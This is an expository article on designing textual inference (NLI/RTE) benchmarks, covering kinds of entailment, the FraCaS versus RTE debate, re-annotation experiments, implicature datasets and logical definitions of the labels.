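# Designing textual inference benchmarks and judging what their scores show about logical reasoning

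## Textual inference as a test of language understanding

Textual inference is the task of deciding whether a sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from a text taken as given, called the premise. Since the 1990s, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, have used this task to measure how well those programs understand what they read. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, each with a premise, a hypothesis, and a gold label, which is the answer counted as correct. A system's score is normally its accuracy, the share of problems on which its answer matches the gold label.

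The task is called both recognizing textual entailment (RTE), a name from a series of public competitions that began in 2005, and natural language inference (NLI), a name that became more common after a 2009 doctoral dissertation. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) notes that many papers treat the two as synonyms. Poliak would have preferred "recognizing textual inference", since critics object that the pairs often call for something looser than what linguists mean by entailment. Natural language understanding (NLU) is the broader ability that the task is supposed to measure.

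### Premise, hypothesis and label

Take the premise "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog." It comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), where it appears with three hypotheses, one for each of the usual labels:

- "A woman is on the phone." This is an **entailment**: anyone who accepts the premise has to accept it too.
- "A woman is sleeping." This is a **contradiction**: the premise rules it out.
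- "A woman is walking her dog." This is **neutral**: the premise doesn't settle whose dog it is or what the two of them are doing there.

(A strict reader might object to the last label, on the ground that a woman who is standing isn't walking anything. Competent people do disagree about such pairs.)

The instructions in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people label these pairs, define a hypothesis as entailed if it is definitely true given the premise and contradicted if it is definitely false. The pair is neutral if the premise doesn't provide enough information to decide. Entailment runs in one direction only. Nobody could work out from "A woman is on the phone" that there was a dog.

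Some benchmarks use other answer formats. The first RTE competition used only True and False, so False covered both contradicted hypotheses and merely unsupported ones. FraCaS, a test suite from 1996, contains questions whose answers are mostly "yes", "no" or "don't know". The RTE series adopted the three labels in its fourth competition, in 2008, and SNLI later made them standard.

### Formal, semantic and probable inference

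People use "follows from" in more than one sense, and the correct label for a pair can depend on which sense is meant. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) distinguish the main senses in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*.

Formal entailment depends only on the form of the sentences. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", and the inference would still hold with any other adjectives in place of "tall" and "thin", because it relies only on the word "and". More precisely, a set of premises T formally entails a hypothesis h if h is true under every interpretation of the non-logical words that makes all of T true. This includes interpretations that depart from ordinary usage, such as one in which "thin" means "wealthy".

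Semantic entailment also depends on what the words mean. T semantically entails h if h is true in every possible world in which all of T is true. For example, "Tom is thin" semantically entails "Tom is not overweight", though the form of the two sentences doesn't guarantee it. Who is thin may vary from world to world, but the concept of thinness stays fixed. This excludes interpretations that change what words mean, so there are fewer cases in which the inference could fail. Every formal entailment is therefore also a semantic entailment, but the reverse isn't true.

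Whether an entailment is formal depends on which premises are stated. The entailment about Tom becomes formal if "Nobody thin is overweight" is added to the premise. Arkoudas and Batzoglou make a similar point about school mathematics. The area of a rectangular field doesn't follow formally from the wording of the exercise, which leaves out the definition of a rectangle and the formula for its area, but the reasoning is deductive throughout. A benchmark builder who wants to test formal inference has to decide how much background knowledge to write down.

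Probable inference is a weaker standard than strict entailment. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006), the paper behind the first RTE competition, counts a text (T) as entailing a hypothesis (H) if, typically, "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". One item's text reports a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993 has the gold label True, although the paper acknowledges that he could in theory have been severely wounded and died months later, in 1994. An earlier version of the paper, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), defined entailment without the words "most likely", although under its guidelines annotators (the people who write or label the items) already had to accept very probable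 inferences.

The difference between probable inference and entailment matters for claims about logic in two ways. First, new information can overturn a probable inference but not a formal or semantic entailment. For example, adding the sentence "The cardinal died of his wounds in January 1994" makes the hypothesis false. Second, if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, and this holds for chains of any length, whereas a chain of probable inferences becomes less certain as it grows. If each of ten steps is 95 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all ten hold is only about 60 percent (0.95 to the tenth power). Even an excellent score on a benchmark of single probable steps is therefore weak evidence about long deductions.

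Other kinds include implicature, where a speaker suggests something without strictly committing to it. "Some students managed to pass the exam" suggests that some failed, but it would still be true if all had passed. Many annotators will still infer that some failed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use the term "entailment by democracy" for the usual practice of labeling as entailment whatever typical annotators perceive as a consequence. They think this is reasonable for studying how people use language, but they object that it provides no standard of correctness, so a system could do well by reproducing common human fallacies.

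The cardinal's death is an entailment under the RTE definition but neutral under the semantic one, so neither answer is right or wrong until the benchmark's builder has said which relation it is meant to test.

### Why inference became the test

The first sustained argument for using inference to test language understanding came from FraCaS, a European project whose members wanted to compare rival theories of meaning and the programs built on them. In *Using the Framework*, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) argued that the ability to draw inferences is "centrally constitutive" of semantic competence, not just a sign of it. On this view, understanding a sentence is largely a matter of knowing what follows from it, so the best test of understanding is to supply some text and ask whether a further claim follows.

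Two of their problems illustrate why inference is an appealing test of understanding. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" implies that some delegates finished the survey. But "No delegate finished the report on time" doesn't imply that no delegate finished the report, because some may have finished it late. Both conclusions just drop "on time" from the premise, so the overlap in wording is nearly the same. To get both right for the right reason, a reader has to understand how "some" and "no" affect the inference.

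The format also has a practical advantage: premise and hypothesis are both ordinary sentences, so the test is neutral between systems that represent meaning in different ways. Cooper and colleagues insisted on including invalid inferences, since a suite with only valid ones would be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating". They also saw a theoretical difficulty in testing invalid inferences. First-order logic, the standard formal language with "all", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "if", is undecidable, which means that no procedure can determine, for every possible argument, whether the conclusion follows. English can express everything first-order logic can and more. A system that has failed to find a proof therefore can't always determine whether there is none or whether it should keep looking.

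Dagan and colleagues had a more practical motive. People can express the same fact in many ways, and most language applications have to handle this variation. A program that answers "Who painted 'The Scream'?" must recognise that a news item about "'The Scream' by Edvard Munch" supports the answer "Edvard Munch painted 'The Scream'". A summariser can drop a sentence that the rest of the summary already entails. A correct machine translation and a good human one should entail each other. Each application had its own community and its own evaluation, so their inference methods were hard to compare. Dagan and colleagues intended the RTE task as a shared evaluation for these methods.

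The two arguments support different conclusions. If Cooper and colleagues are right, systematic failure at inference counts against understanding, but success on a few hundred problems shows only that the system handled those problems. They acknowledged that some items looked so elementary that solving them in isolation "should perhaps not be counted for very much", and that picking the relevant premises out of a long text would be much harder. Dagan and colleagues hypothesized that one generic task could serve many applications, but warned that results on their data don't directly predict performance in any particular application. They also described much of the work as concerning "rather shallow linguistic levels" instead of the delicate logical questions of the classical literature, so citing an RTE score as evidence about logic uses the test for a purpose its designers set aside.

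In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave a further reason to want inference data. They saw the task as a way to test neural networks that learn their own representations of meaning. Such networks need a great many examples, and the existing collections were far too small, so the team built SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs and was about a hundred times the size of anything comparable.

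### The main datasets

Eight datasets recur in the debate over what such scores mean. In the table, crowd workers are people paid per task through an online marketplace, and a solver is a program that checks whether one formula follows from others.

| Dataset | First released | Size | Source of the sentences | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS | 1996 | 346 problems | Specialists in semantics | The same specialists |
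| RTE (first competition) | 2005 | 567 development and 800 test pairs | News text and application data, with hypotheses chosen or written by annotators | Annotators |
| SICK | 2014 | About 10,000 pairs | Image and video captions, simplified and altered by rule | Crowd workers |
| SNLI | 2015 | 570,152 pairs | Photo captions, with hypotheses by crowd workers | Crowd workers |
| MultiNLI | 2017 | About 433,000 pairs | Ten genres of speech and writing, with hypotheses by crowd workers | Crowd workers |
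| ANLI | 2019 | About 169,000 pairs | Mostly Wikipedia, with hypotheses by crowd workers trying to fool a model | Crowd workers |
| RuleTaker | 2020 | About 500,000 questions | A program that generates facts and rules in simple English | Computed from the rules |
| FOLIO | 2022 | About 1,400 conclusions | People writing from Wikipedia topics | A solver, run on hand-written formulas |

Larger inference benchmarks do not necessarily test more logical reasoning. In *An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection*, Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues write that FraCaS covers many kinds of inference in very few problems, all of them constructed and mostly logical. RTE introduced natural text, but they think most of its difficulty comes from complicated syntax. SNLI is large enough to train on, but its reasoning is tied to scenes that could be photographed, and they point out that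 it is hard to imagine a picture with the caption "all men are human".

RuleTaker and FOLIO get their labels from logic, so annotators don't decide whether the conclusion follows. The drawback in RuleTaker is that the language is very simple, with typical sentences such as "Dave is green" and "Big people are rough". FOLIO still relies on human judgement to translate English into formulas, and *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes kinds of English sentence that allow more than one translation.

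### From a score to a claim

If a system scores 90 percent on the SNLI test set, concluding that it can reason requires several further inferences, and each needs its own evidence. The conclusion depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

A score of 90 percent on 10,000 pairs means that the system gave the gold label on 9,000 of them. As an estimate of its accuracy on new pairs made in the same way, the score has a margin of error of about 0.6 of a percentage point either way. On the 346 problems of FraCaS the margin would be about 3 points, and it is much larger within single topics. *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney's machine-readable edition, lists eight problems about verbs, so one answer changes that topic's score by 12.5 points. Benchmarks also differ in the score a program would get by always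 giving the same label, which is about 52 percent on FraCaS, where 180 of the answers are "yes", 50 percent on the first RTE test, and about a third on SNLI.

The next claim is that the system judges whether hypotheses follow, in the sense the benchmark intends. This requires gold labels that track the intended relation, and no easier way for the system to arrive at them. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show why a high score alone can't establish this. Any set of observations fits several descriptions that disagree about cases not yet seen. A score of 90% on SNLI is consistent with a system that recognises entailment in general, but also with one that recognises it only in photo captions, and perhaps with one that recognises the wording crowd workers use when asked for a false sentence. Items that differ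 in the suspect feature can distinguish these possibilities, while more items collected in the same way may never do so.

People draw conclusions about language understanding, or about logical reasoning in language, from how well a system judges the inference relation. Those conclusions depend on the range of sentences and inference patterns tested. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) explains how MultiNLI addresses part of this range. All ten genres appear in the test data but only five in the training data, so one can compare a system's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. Poliak criticizes SNLI and MultiNLI because a single accuracy figure doesn't reveal which types of reasoning a model performs. A system could be nearly perfect on synonyms and very poor with "no" and "unless", and if the second kind of item is rare, the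 total will hardly show it.

**Reasoning in general.** The last step, from textual inference to reasoning in general, is a common one. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measurement to Meaning* that developers and researchers support claims of general reasoning with performance on narrow benchmarks, such as graduate-level exam questions. Such claims need evidence from other tasks, which an inference benchmark cannot supply.

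Reynolds's central point is that good evidence for each of two inferences doesn't automatically support the longer inference made by joining them. The system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period all have to match where the two inferences join, or somebody has to show that the difference is harmless. If one study found that SNLI accuracy carries over to new captions, and another found that systems good at RuleTaker also do well in logic examinations, the two findings together would give no reason to expect that a high SNLI score predicts a good examination result. Both findings would be about "entailment", but the captions call for everyday knowledge and probable guesses, while RuleTaker's answers follow from its stated rules.

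Each decision in building a benchmark affects one of these moves. The choice of inference and the wording of the labels determine which relation a score could measure. How the builder collects sentences, handles disagreement between annotators and checks for wrong gold labels determines whether a high score reflects that relation or something easier. Tests of single inference patterns, problems generated from formal logic, and the scoring of proofs as well as answers affect whether success in recognizing the relation is evidence of an ability.

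## Deciding which kind of inference to test

A benchmark builder has to decide what counts as following from a text before collecting any sentences. FraCaS bases its answers on what must be true if the premises are true, while the first RTE competition bases them on what a typical reader would conclude.

### FraCaS and RTE

The semanticists behind FraCaS sorted their problems by linguistic phenomenon. Poliak lists the nine headings: quantifiers (words such as "every" and "most"), plurals, anaphora (expressions that refer back, such as pronouns), ellipsis (words left out because the reader can supply them), adjectives, comparatives, temporal reference, verbs, and attitudes (verbs such as "know" and "believe"). Problem 065 shows what it takes for the answer to be neither yes nor no:

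- Premise 1: A Scandinavian won the Nobel Prize.
- Premise 2: Every Swede is Scandinavian.
- Question: Did a Swede win the Nobel Prize?

The premises that a Scandinavian won the Nobel Prize and that every Swede is a Scandinavian don't settle whether a Swede won it. Both premises would be true whether the only winner was a Swede or a Norwegian, so the gold label is "unknown". The second premise allows a step from Swedes to Scandinavians, but answering yes would require the reverse step. If the first premise had been "A Swede won the Nobel Prize", it would have followed that a Scandinavian did.

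Answering yes is wrong by the FraCaS standard if the answer relies on facts missing from the premises. A reader might answer yes here because Selma Lagerlöf, a Swede, won the prize for literature in 1909, but neither premise mentions her.

RTE items, by contrast, follow a definition of entailment by Dagan and colleagues that assumes the reader brings "common background knowledge" to the text. One item from the third competition reports that Spain's prime minister visited Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, and that the presidents of those countries agreed to collaborate in the United Nations and elsewhere. The hypothesis is "Brazil is part of the United Nations", and the gold label is yes. *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems* (Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) supplies the missing premise that collaborating in the UN requires being part of it.

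Let T be the text, K the reader's background knowledge and h the hypothesis. FraCaS tests whether T entails h. RTE tests roughly whether T and K together make h at least very likely, and nobody has written K down. If K already contains the fact that Brazil is a UN member, then K alone entails h, and a system can answer correctly without reading the text. A benchmark that allows background knowledge therefore needs items where T and K together support h but K alone doesn't. Problem 065 has the opposite risk, because knowing about real Nobel Prize winners can lead a reader to the wrong answer.

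### The dispute over world knowledge

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch, linguists at the Palo Alto Research Center, criticised the RTE definition in 2005. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, they wanted the definition to limit the use of world knowledge and to separate entailment from both conversational and conventional implicature. The step from "some" to "not all" is a conversational implicature, while a conventional one comes with a particular word, as "but" suggests a contrast. Poliak quotes their argument that language systems "cannot be held responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world", though a system that can't cope with textual inferences can't claim to understand language either. On this view, the Brazil item tests both world knowledge and language understanding, so a wrong answer doesn't show which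 one the system lacks.

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, replied in 2006. By Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's account, he resisted having experts prescribe which inferences are allowed. He thought the annotation task should come naturally to people with no training, and that NLP should model the inferences people make in practical settings, including implicatures. The abstract of a talk by Manning (2006), in *Robust Textual Inference*, describes the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that takes. The case for this is strongest in applications. Someone searching for the year in which the cardinal from the Guadalajara shootout died wants the 1993 news report, even though it doesn't strictly entail the answer.

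Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen answered him the same year in *Circumscribing is not excluding*. As the title suggests, marking off the inferences that rest on language alone doesn't exclude the others from the test. Their group's later work fits this reply. *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007) describes how a team that included all three entered the third RTE competition with both a strict and a looser version of its entailment detector.

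The two sides agreed more than their exchange suggests. Both preferred "inference" to "entailment" as a name for what RTE tested. They disagreed over whether a benchmark should record which kind of inference each item needs, and over who is qualified to judge. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski see a trade-off between a precise definition, which may be impractical, and a natural one, which may be ill-defined. They find that the field has reached no formal consensus since then but has clearly drifted towards Manning's side, with SNLI and MultiNLI as the main examples.

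Claims about logical reasoning, though, are hard to support without the distinction that Zaenen and colleagues wanted, because a system could score well on "what would a person conclude?" by knowing a lot about the world. Whether anyone can draw the distinction reliably is an open question, and two small experiments from Gothenburg offer some evidence.

In the first, Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues gave 15 FraCaS problems to 46 people, mostly university employees, and told them to use only the information in the sentences. The participants' answers largely matched the semanticists' where the gold label was yes or no. They varied most where it was "don't know", and some people answered yes, possibly because they had used background knowledge despite the instructions. The problems were hand-picked and most of the participants had Swedish as their first language, so this was only a pilot. It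 still partly supports Manning, because non-specialists reproduced many strict labels, but they were least reliable on problems like 065, where the right answer requires ignoring background knowledge.

### What experts made of the RTE answers

For the second experiment, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2020), in *Improving the precision of natural textual entailment problem datasets*, drew 150 problems at random from the development data of the third RTE competition. All had the gold label yes. Three experts in logic or linguistics re-judged each problem, with instructions to look out for missing premises. They could answer yes and list any extra assumption they had relied on, or answer no and give a reason. (An earlier account of the experiment puts the number of problems at 130.) One expert skipped one problem, which left 449 judgements:

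| Expert's answer | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with nothing missing | 223 | 50% |
| Yes, given an extra premise | 146 | 33% |
| No, with a reason | 47 | 10% |
| No, without a reason | 33 | 7% |

The experts upheld RTE's gold label 82 percent of the time if a conditional yes (the second row) counts as agreement, but only half the time if it counts as a doubt, which is how Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis treat it.

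One item shows why they count it as a doubt. The text says that Philip Morris makes Marlboro cigarettes, and the hypothesis is that Philip Morris owns the Marlboro brand. Two experts answered yes, if making something implies owning the brand. The third answered no, because making it doesn't imply owning the brand. All three noticed that the text doesn't say who owns the brand, and they disagreed only about whether to assume that the maker does.

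The figures for the whole sample show the same pattern. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance level and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.21 when Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis sorted the answers into yes and no, and 0.33 when they sorted them into certain and doubtful. So the experts agreed more on whether something was missing than on whether the hypothesis followed. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis call the agreement good, which seems generous. All three experts fell on the same side of the certain/doubtful line for 48 percent of the problems, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin tosses.

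This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Zaenen and her colleagues were right that many RTE labels depend on more than the text. But even specialists who were told to be careful disagreed about which assumptions were acceptable, so replacing ordinary readers with semanticists doesn't settle which ones to allow.

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis then went through the answers themselves and gave each problem a final verdict: 44 were a plain yes, 64 were a yes with added premises, and 42 were a no. This is harsher than the experts' raw answers because one expert's objection was enough if the two of them found it compelling. They traced most of the 42 rejected labels to a few habits of loose reading:

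- **Taking a claim as a fact (12 problems).** The British Medical Association warned that mental health problems in the young were on the rise, and the hypothesis is that they increase.
- **Taking an intention or a permission as an event (8 problems).** Milan allowed the footballer Ray Wilkins to leave in 1987 to join Paris Saint-Germain, and the hypothesis is that he left in 1987.
- **Taking the past for the present (6 problems).** A Dutch coalition of three parties has collapsed, and the hypothesis is that three parties form a Dutch coalition government.
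- **Swapping a specific description for a more general one (5 problems).** Qin Shi Huang was the first emperor of a unified China, and the hypothesis drops the word "unified".

Many of these labels are defensible under the RTE definition. Anyone reading that Milan let Wilkins go to join another club in 1987 would conclude that he went. The labels are errors only if the text must logically guarantee the conclusion, which the RTE organisers didn't require. But someone who cites an RTE score as evidence of logical reasoning does require it, and on these items a system gets credit for conclusions that don't strictly follow.

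### Writing out the missing premises

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis's remedy is to keep the natural text and add whatever the experts said was missing. Take the problem about Carl Smith, who hit a lamp-post while skating and fell into a coma. The text says that on August 8 his parents consented to his life support machine being turned off. The hypothesis is that he died on August 8, with the gold label yes. The experts' answers supplied two further premises:

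1. The machine went off on the same day that the parents gave their consent.
2. Turning off a life support machine always results in the patient's death.

The text and the first premise entail that the machine went off on August 8. Adding the second premise entails that he died, but not that he died on August 8, because patients can live for hours or days without the machine. The repaired problem needs a third premise, that death comes on the same day. Readers can easily supply this premise without noticing. A solver given the problem as formulas would fail to find a proof without this premise, which is a good reason to run a solver on repaired items.

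The second premise isn't true of every patient, but this matters less because a test of logic requires only that the inference be valid, and an inference can be valid even when a premise is false.

The method's main advantage is that people no longer have to guess which facts to ignore. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that their experts treated the texts as partly fictional and set aside some but not all of their own knowledge. One text says that an atomic bomb "was exploded on Hiroshima" in 1945. An expert denied that a bomb was dropped on the city, reasoning that bombs can explode without being dropped, although the expert presumably knew that this one was dropped. How much knowledge to set aside is a matter of taste. Once people list what they assumed, the builder can see how much each of them set aside.

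The method also avoids a difficulty with the boundary drawn by Zaenen and colleagues, which requires separating word meanings from facts about the world. "Murder" seems to entail "kill" because of what the words mean, while Philip Morris's ownership of Marlboro looks like a fact about business. But the assumption that making a brand of cigarettes involves owning the brand could be either. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis found the two hard to tell apart, so they record the assumption without requiring anyone to classify it.

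This work is slow, however. The 150 problems took nearly six months to collect, and each took several minutes of an expert's time. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, in *What Kind of Natural Language Inference are NLP Systems Learning*, propose a rule for doing it on a larger scale. At least four experts judge each item. If more than half of those who mention a given premise use it to support a yes, the item is included as an entailment with that premise written out. A vote is a reasonable way to decide what most people are willing to assume, and whether the hypothesis follows from that assumption no longer depends on the vote.

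### Implicature and presupposition

Even a complete list of facts may not determine the label, because people read the same words more or less strictly in different settings. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis give the example "Three representatives are needed." A lawyer reading this in a legal text would probably accept more than three, but in casual conversation most people would take it to mean exactly three. So "Four representatives would be too many" follows in conversation but not in the legal text. A benchmark that presents the sentence without a setting omits information that even a competent reader needs to choose the label.

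The conversational reading of "three" is an implicature. A presupposition is something that a speaker takes for granted in saying a sentence. The usual test is to negate the sentence and see whether the inference survives. "The chocolate cake is delicious" entails that something is delicious, but "The chocolate cake is not delicious" doesn't. Both sentences presuppose that there is a cake.

FraCaS contains presuppositions but treats them as ordinary logical inferences. In problem 334, the premise is "Smith knew that ITEL had won the contract in 1992", and it follows that ITEL won. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues point out that the conclusion would still follow if Smith did *not* know, and they suggest adding that version as a second item. A correct answer to the first item alone doesn't show whether a system has recognised a presupposition.

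In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Williams, Bhooshan and colleagues (2020) built a dataset, IMPPRES, to test both kinds of inference. It has more than 25,000 semi-automatically generated pairs. They used it to test three systems trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. MultiNLI seems to contain very few pairs that involve these inferences, but BERT still reliably labelled the step from "some" to "not all" as an entailment. For some triggers, such as "only", it also recognised the presupposition even under negation.

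Whether BERT did well on "some" depends on the relation the test is meant to measure. It did well by Manning's standard, since people do draw that inference, but by the FraCaS standard it made a mistake every time.

Presuppositions become harder to label inside "if" sentences. Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *Let's CONFER*, made 18,000 pairs to test this. They prompted GPT-3.5 with linguists' templates to write 3,600 conditionals, then embedded each one under a negation, a question and a belief report. That gave 14,400 premises, each paired with the presupposition as its hypothesis, and a contradictory hypothesis for each original sentence made up the rest. Three of their sentences show the problem:

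- "If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party." This doesn't tell us that Guy has a daughter, so the label is neutral.
- "If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit." People conclude only that he has a wetsuit if he is a diver. The label for "John has a wetsuit" is again neutral.
- "If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up at the airport." People conclude that John has a sister whether or not he flies, and the label is entailment.

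GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did best of the four models they prompted. It scored 64 percent with no examples and 66 percent with one example of each sentence type. With no examples, it did worst on sentences like the one about Toronto. Its recall there (the share of the correct labels that it recovered) was 0.54 when the presupposition came from a possessive such as "his sister" and 0.35 when it came from "again". Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are of historical interest, and how the labels and the prompt fit together matters more to anyone designing a test.

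The prompt asked whether the hypothesis must always be true if the premise is. For the Toronto sentence, a standard theory of presupposition predicts only that if John flies to Toronto, he has a sister, whereas people conclude that he has a sister. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem, and Azin and colleagues acknowledge that no comprehensive theory resolves it. A model that answered "neutral" may have missed the presupposition, or it may have applied the prompt's strict test and reached a defensible answer. The two annotators agreed on 99.86 percent of the pairs that both labelled, which shows how consistently they applied the scheme but not whether "entailment" is the right name for the relation. Asking models separately what the speaker takes for granted would help to distinguish the two explanations for a "neutral" answer.

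### How much of inference the datasets cover

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis argue that the best-known datasets cover only a small part of human reasoning. In their view, the part each dataset covers reflects the systems its builders had in mind, which were logic-based systems for FraCaS and neural networks for SNLI. The table gives their 2019 view of the kinds of reasoning each family of systems had been able to show on its own benchmarks.

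| Contrast | Neural systems (mainly MultiNLI) | Logic-based systems (FraCaS) |
|---|---|---|
| About a particular situation, or general | Particular | General |
| Precise or loose | Loose | Precise |
| Open or controlled text | Both | Controlled |
| Needing outside knowledge, or self-contained | Self-contained | Self-contained |
| In dialogue or not | Not in dialogue | Not in dialogue |

They are inconsistent about the first row, since elsewhere in the same paper they say that MultiNLI does go beyond particular situations. At the time, BERT scored 86.7 percent on MultiNLI, while their own logic-based system scored 83 percent on about half of FraCaS. Comparing those two figures would be a mistake, given the second row. Training on one dataset and testing on another produced large drops in accuracy (see the section on testing one inference pattern at a time).

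A pair from SNLI shows how loose a standard of inference can be. The premise describes a man selling donuts to a customer at a world exhibition event in the city of Angeles, the hypothesis describes a woman drinking coffee in a small cafe, and the gold label is contradiction. To reach that label, a reader has to assume that both sentences describe the same scene and that "a man" and "a woman" refer to the same person, who can't be both. In a contract or a police report, the two sentences could easily be true together. Learning to make those assumptions helps a system interpret captions but can mislead it when it reads legal texts.

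Both sides lack the kind of inference in the last row of the table. In Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis's example, one speaker begins to say that Mont Blanc is higher than something, the other supplies "Mt. Ararat?", and the first agrees. The second speaker then objects that Ararat is higher, and the first gives in. The conclusion that both believe Ararat is higher follows from the whole dialogue but not from its first half. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis knew of no dataset that tested this kind of updating.

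They want a general-purpose dataset to include both sides of every contrast. This is good advice for coverage, but it makes a single total score harder to interpret, because precise and loose items can require different answers to the same pair of sentences. They also suggest that whoever proposes a new dataset should state where it falls on each contrast, which is easier to adopt.

*A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference* (Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh) divides valid inferences into deductive and defeasible ones. Deductive inferences include both formal and semantic entailment. An example of a defeasible inference is the step from "The streets are wet" to "It has rained".

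Gubelmann and colleagues then try to place MultiNLI in this scheme and conclude that it is about defeasible reasoning, although its instructions sound deductive. Crowd workers were asked for a sentence that is "definitely correct" given the premise. But one premise, "iuh-huh how about any matching programs", is a question, which can't entail anything because it is neither true nor false. In another pair, a speaker who insists on having said all along "that I have no proofs" supposedly contradicts "I've always had the proof that he did it." But the speaker could have been lying, in which case there is no contradiction.

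Their evidence is a reading of selected items, so it doesn't show how many pairs are affected. The RTE experiment offers a way to estimate that number by drawing a random sample of pairs labelled as entailments and having experts write down everything they had to assume.

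## Defining the labels

Annotators learn what a benchmark's labels mean from its instructions. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues showed crowd workers the caption of a photo but not the photo. Using only the caption and what they knew about the world, the workers wrote three new captions: one that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. These became the entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses. The instructions contained examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

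- **Definitely true:** "There are animals outdoors."
- **Might be true:** "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- **Definitely false:** "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Bowman and colleagues explained to the workers that the last caption is false because "it's impossible for the dogs to be both running and sitting". This assumes that the pets are the two dogs, which doesn't follow from the sentences alone, since somebody else's pets could be on a couch while the dogs run.

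### The same-scene assumption

Bowman and colleagues deliberately assumed that the two sentences in a pair describe the same event, to solve a problem with earlier datasets. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences report the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two boats. A builder has to choose one policy for the whole dataset, and both have drawbacks. Without the same-event assumption, only sweeping claims such as "No boat has ever sunk" can contradict anything. If the assumption is applied, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court, because the two sentences can't describe the same event.

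Photos make the assumption more natural. Given the caption "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker can safely suppose that the dog is the most prominent thing in the picture and very likely the only dog, so a false caption about "the dog" refers to that dog.

The SNLI pair from the previous section, about the donut seller and the woman in a café, shows how much a label can depend on the assumption. In first-order logic, the premise is roughly that there is an x such that x is a man and x is selling donuts, and the hypothesis is that there is a y such that y is a woman and y is drinking coffee. Both can be true together, so on a strict reading the pair is neutral. To get the gold label, contradiction, a reader has to treat x and y as the same person.

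Even a shared scene doesn't guarantee that. A world exhibition could easily have a small café, and one photo could show both people. The label also depends on assuming that a caption mentions whatever matters most in the picture, so a caption about somebody else must be wrong. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, suspect that SNLI involves a similar "implicit closed-world assumption", in which readers treat the premise as complete enough to count what it leaves out as absent. Another SNLI pair fits this suspicion. The premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road", and all five annotators chose contradiction.

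In SNLI, "contradiction" means something close to "would be the wrong caption for this photo". Annotators apply that standard fairly consistently, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. But a system that has learned this standard will label some compatible sentences as contradictions. Benchmark designers who want to test logical contradiction can avoid the problem by fixing who and what the sentences are about, for instance with names and dates. "Ana Ruiz spent all of 3 May in Lima" contradicts "Ana Ruiz was in Oslo on 3 May" without any assumption that both describe the same photo.

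### Three logical readings of the labels

Even when it is clear which individuals the premise p and the hypothesis h refer to, so that each makes a definite claim, the three labels can stand for different logical relations. Blanck and colleagues compare three ways to define the labels. In all three, a pair is neutral if it is neither an entailment nor a contradiction.

| Reading | p entails h | p contradicts h |
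|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | p is false or h is true | p is false or h is false |
| Strict conditional | No possible world makes p true and h false | No possible world makes p and h both true |
| Existential import | As for the strict conditional, and some possible world makes p true | As for the strict conditional, and some possible world makes p true |

The material conditional is the "if" of elementary logic, and it depends only on what is actually true. It leaves no room for neutral pairs:

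1. If p doesn't entail h, then p is true and h is false.
2. If p doesn't contradict h, then p is true and h is true.

If p entails h whenever p is false or h is true, and contradicts h whenever p is false or h is false, then no pair can be neutral, because h would have to be both true and false. Every pair is an entailment or a contradiction, and if p is false it is both. This can't be what anyone means by the labels, since on a rainy day "It is raining" would entail "Paris is in France".

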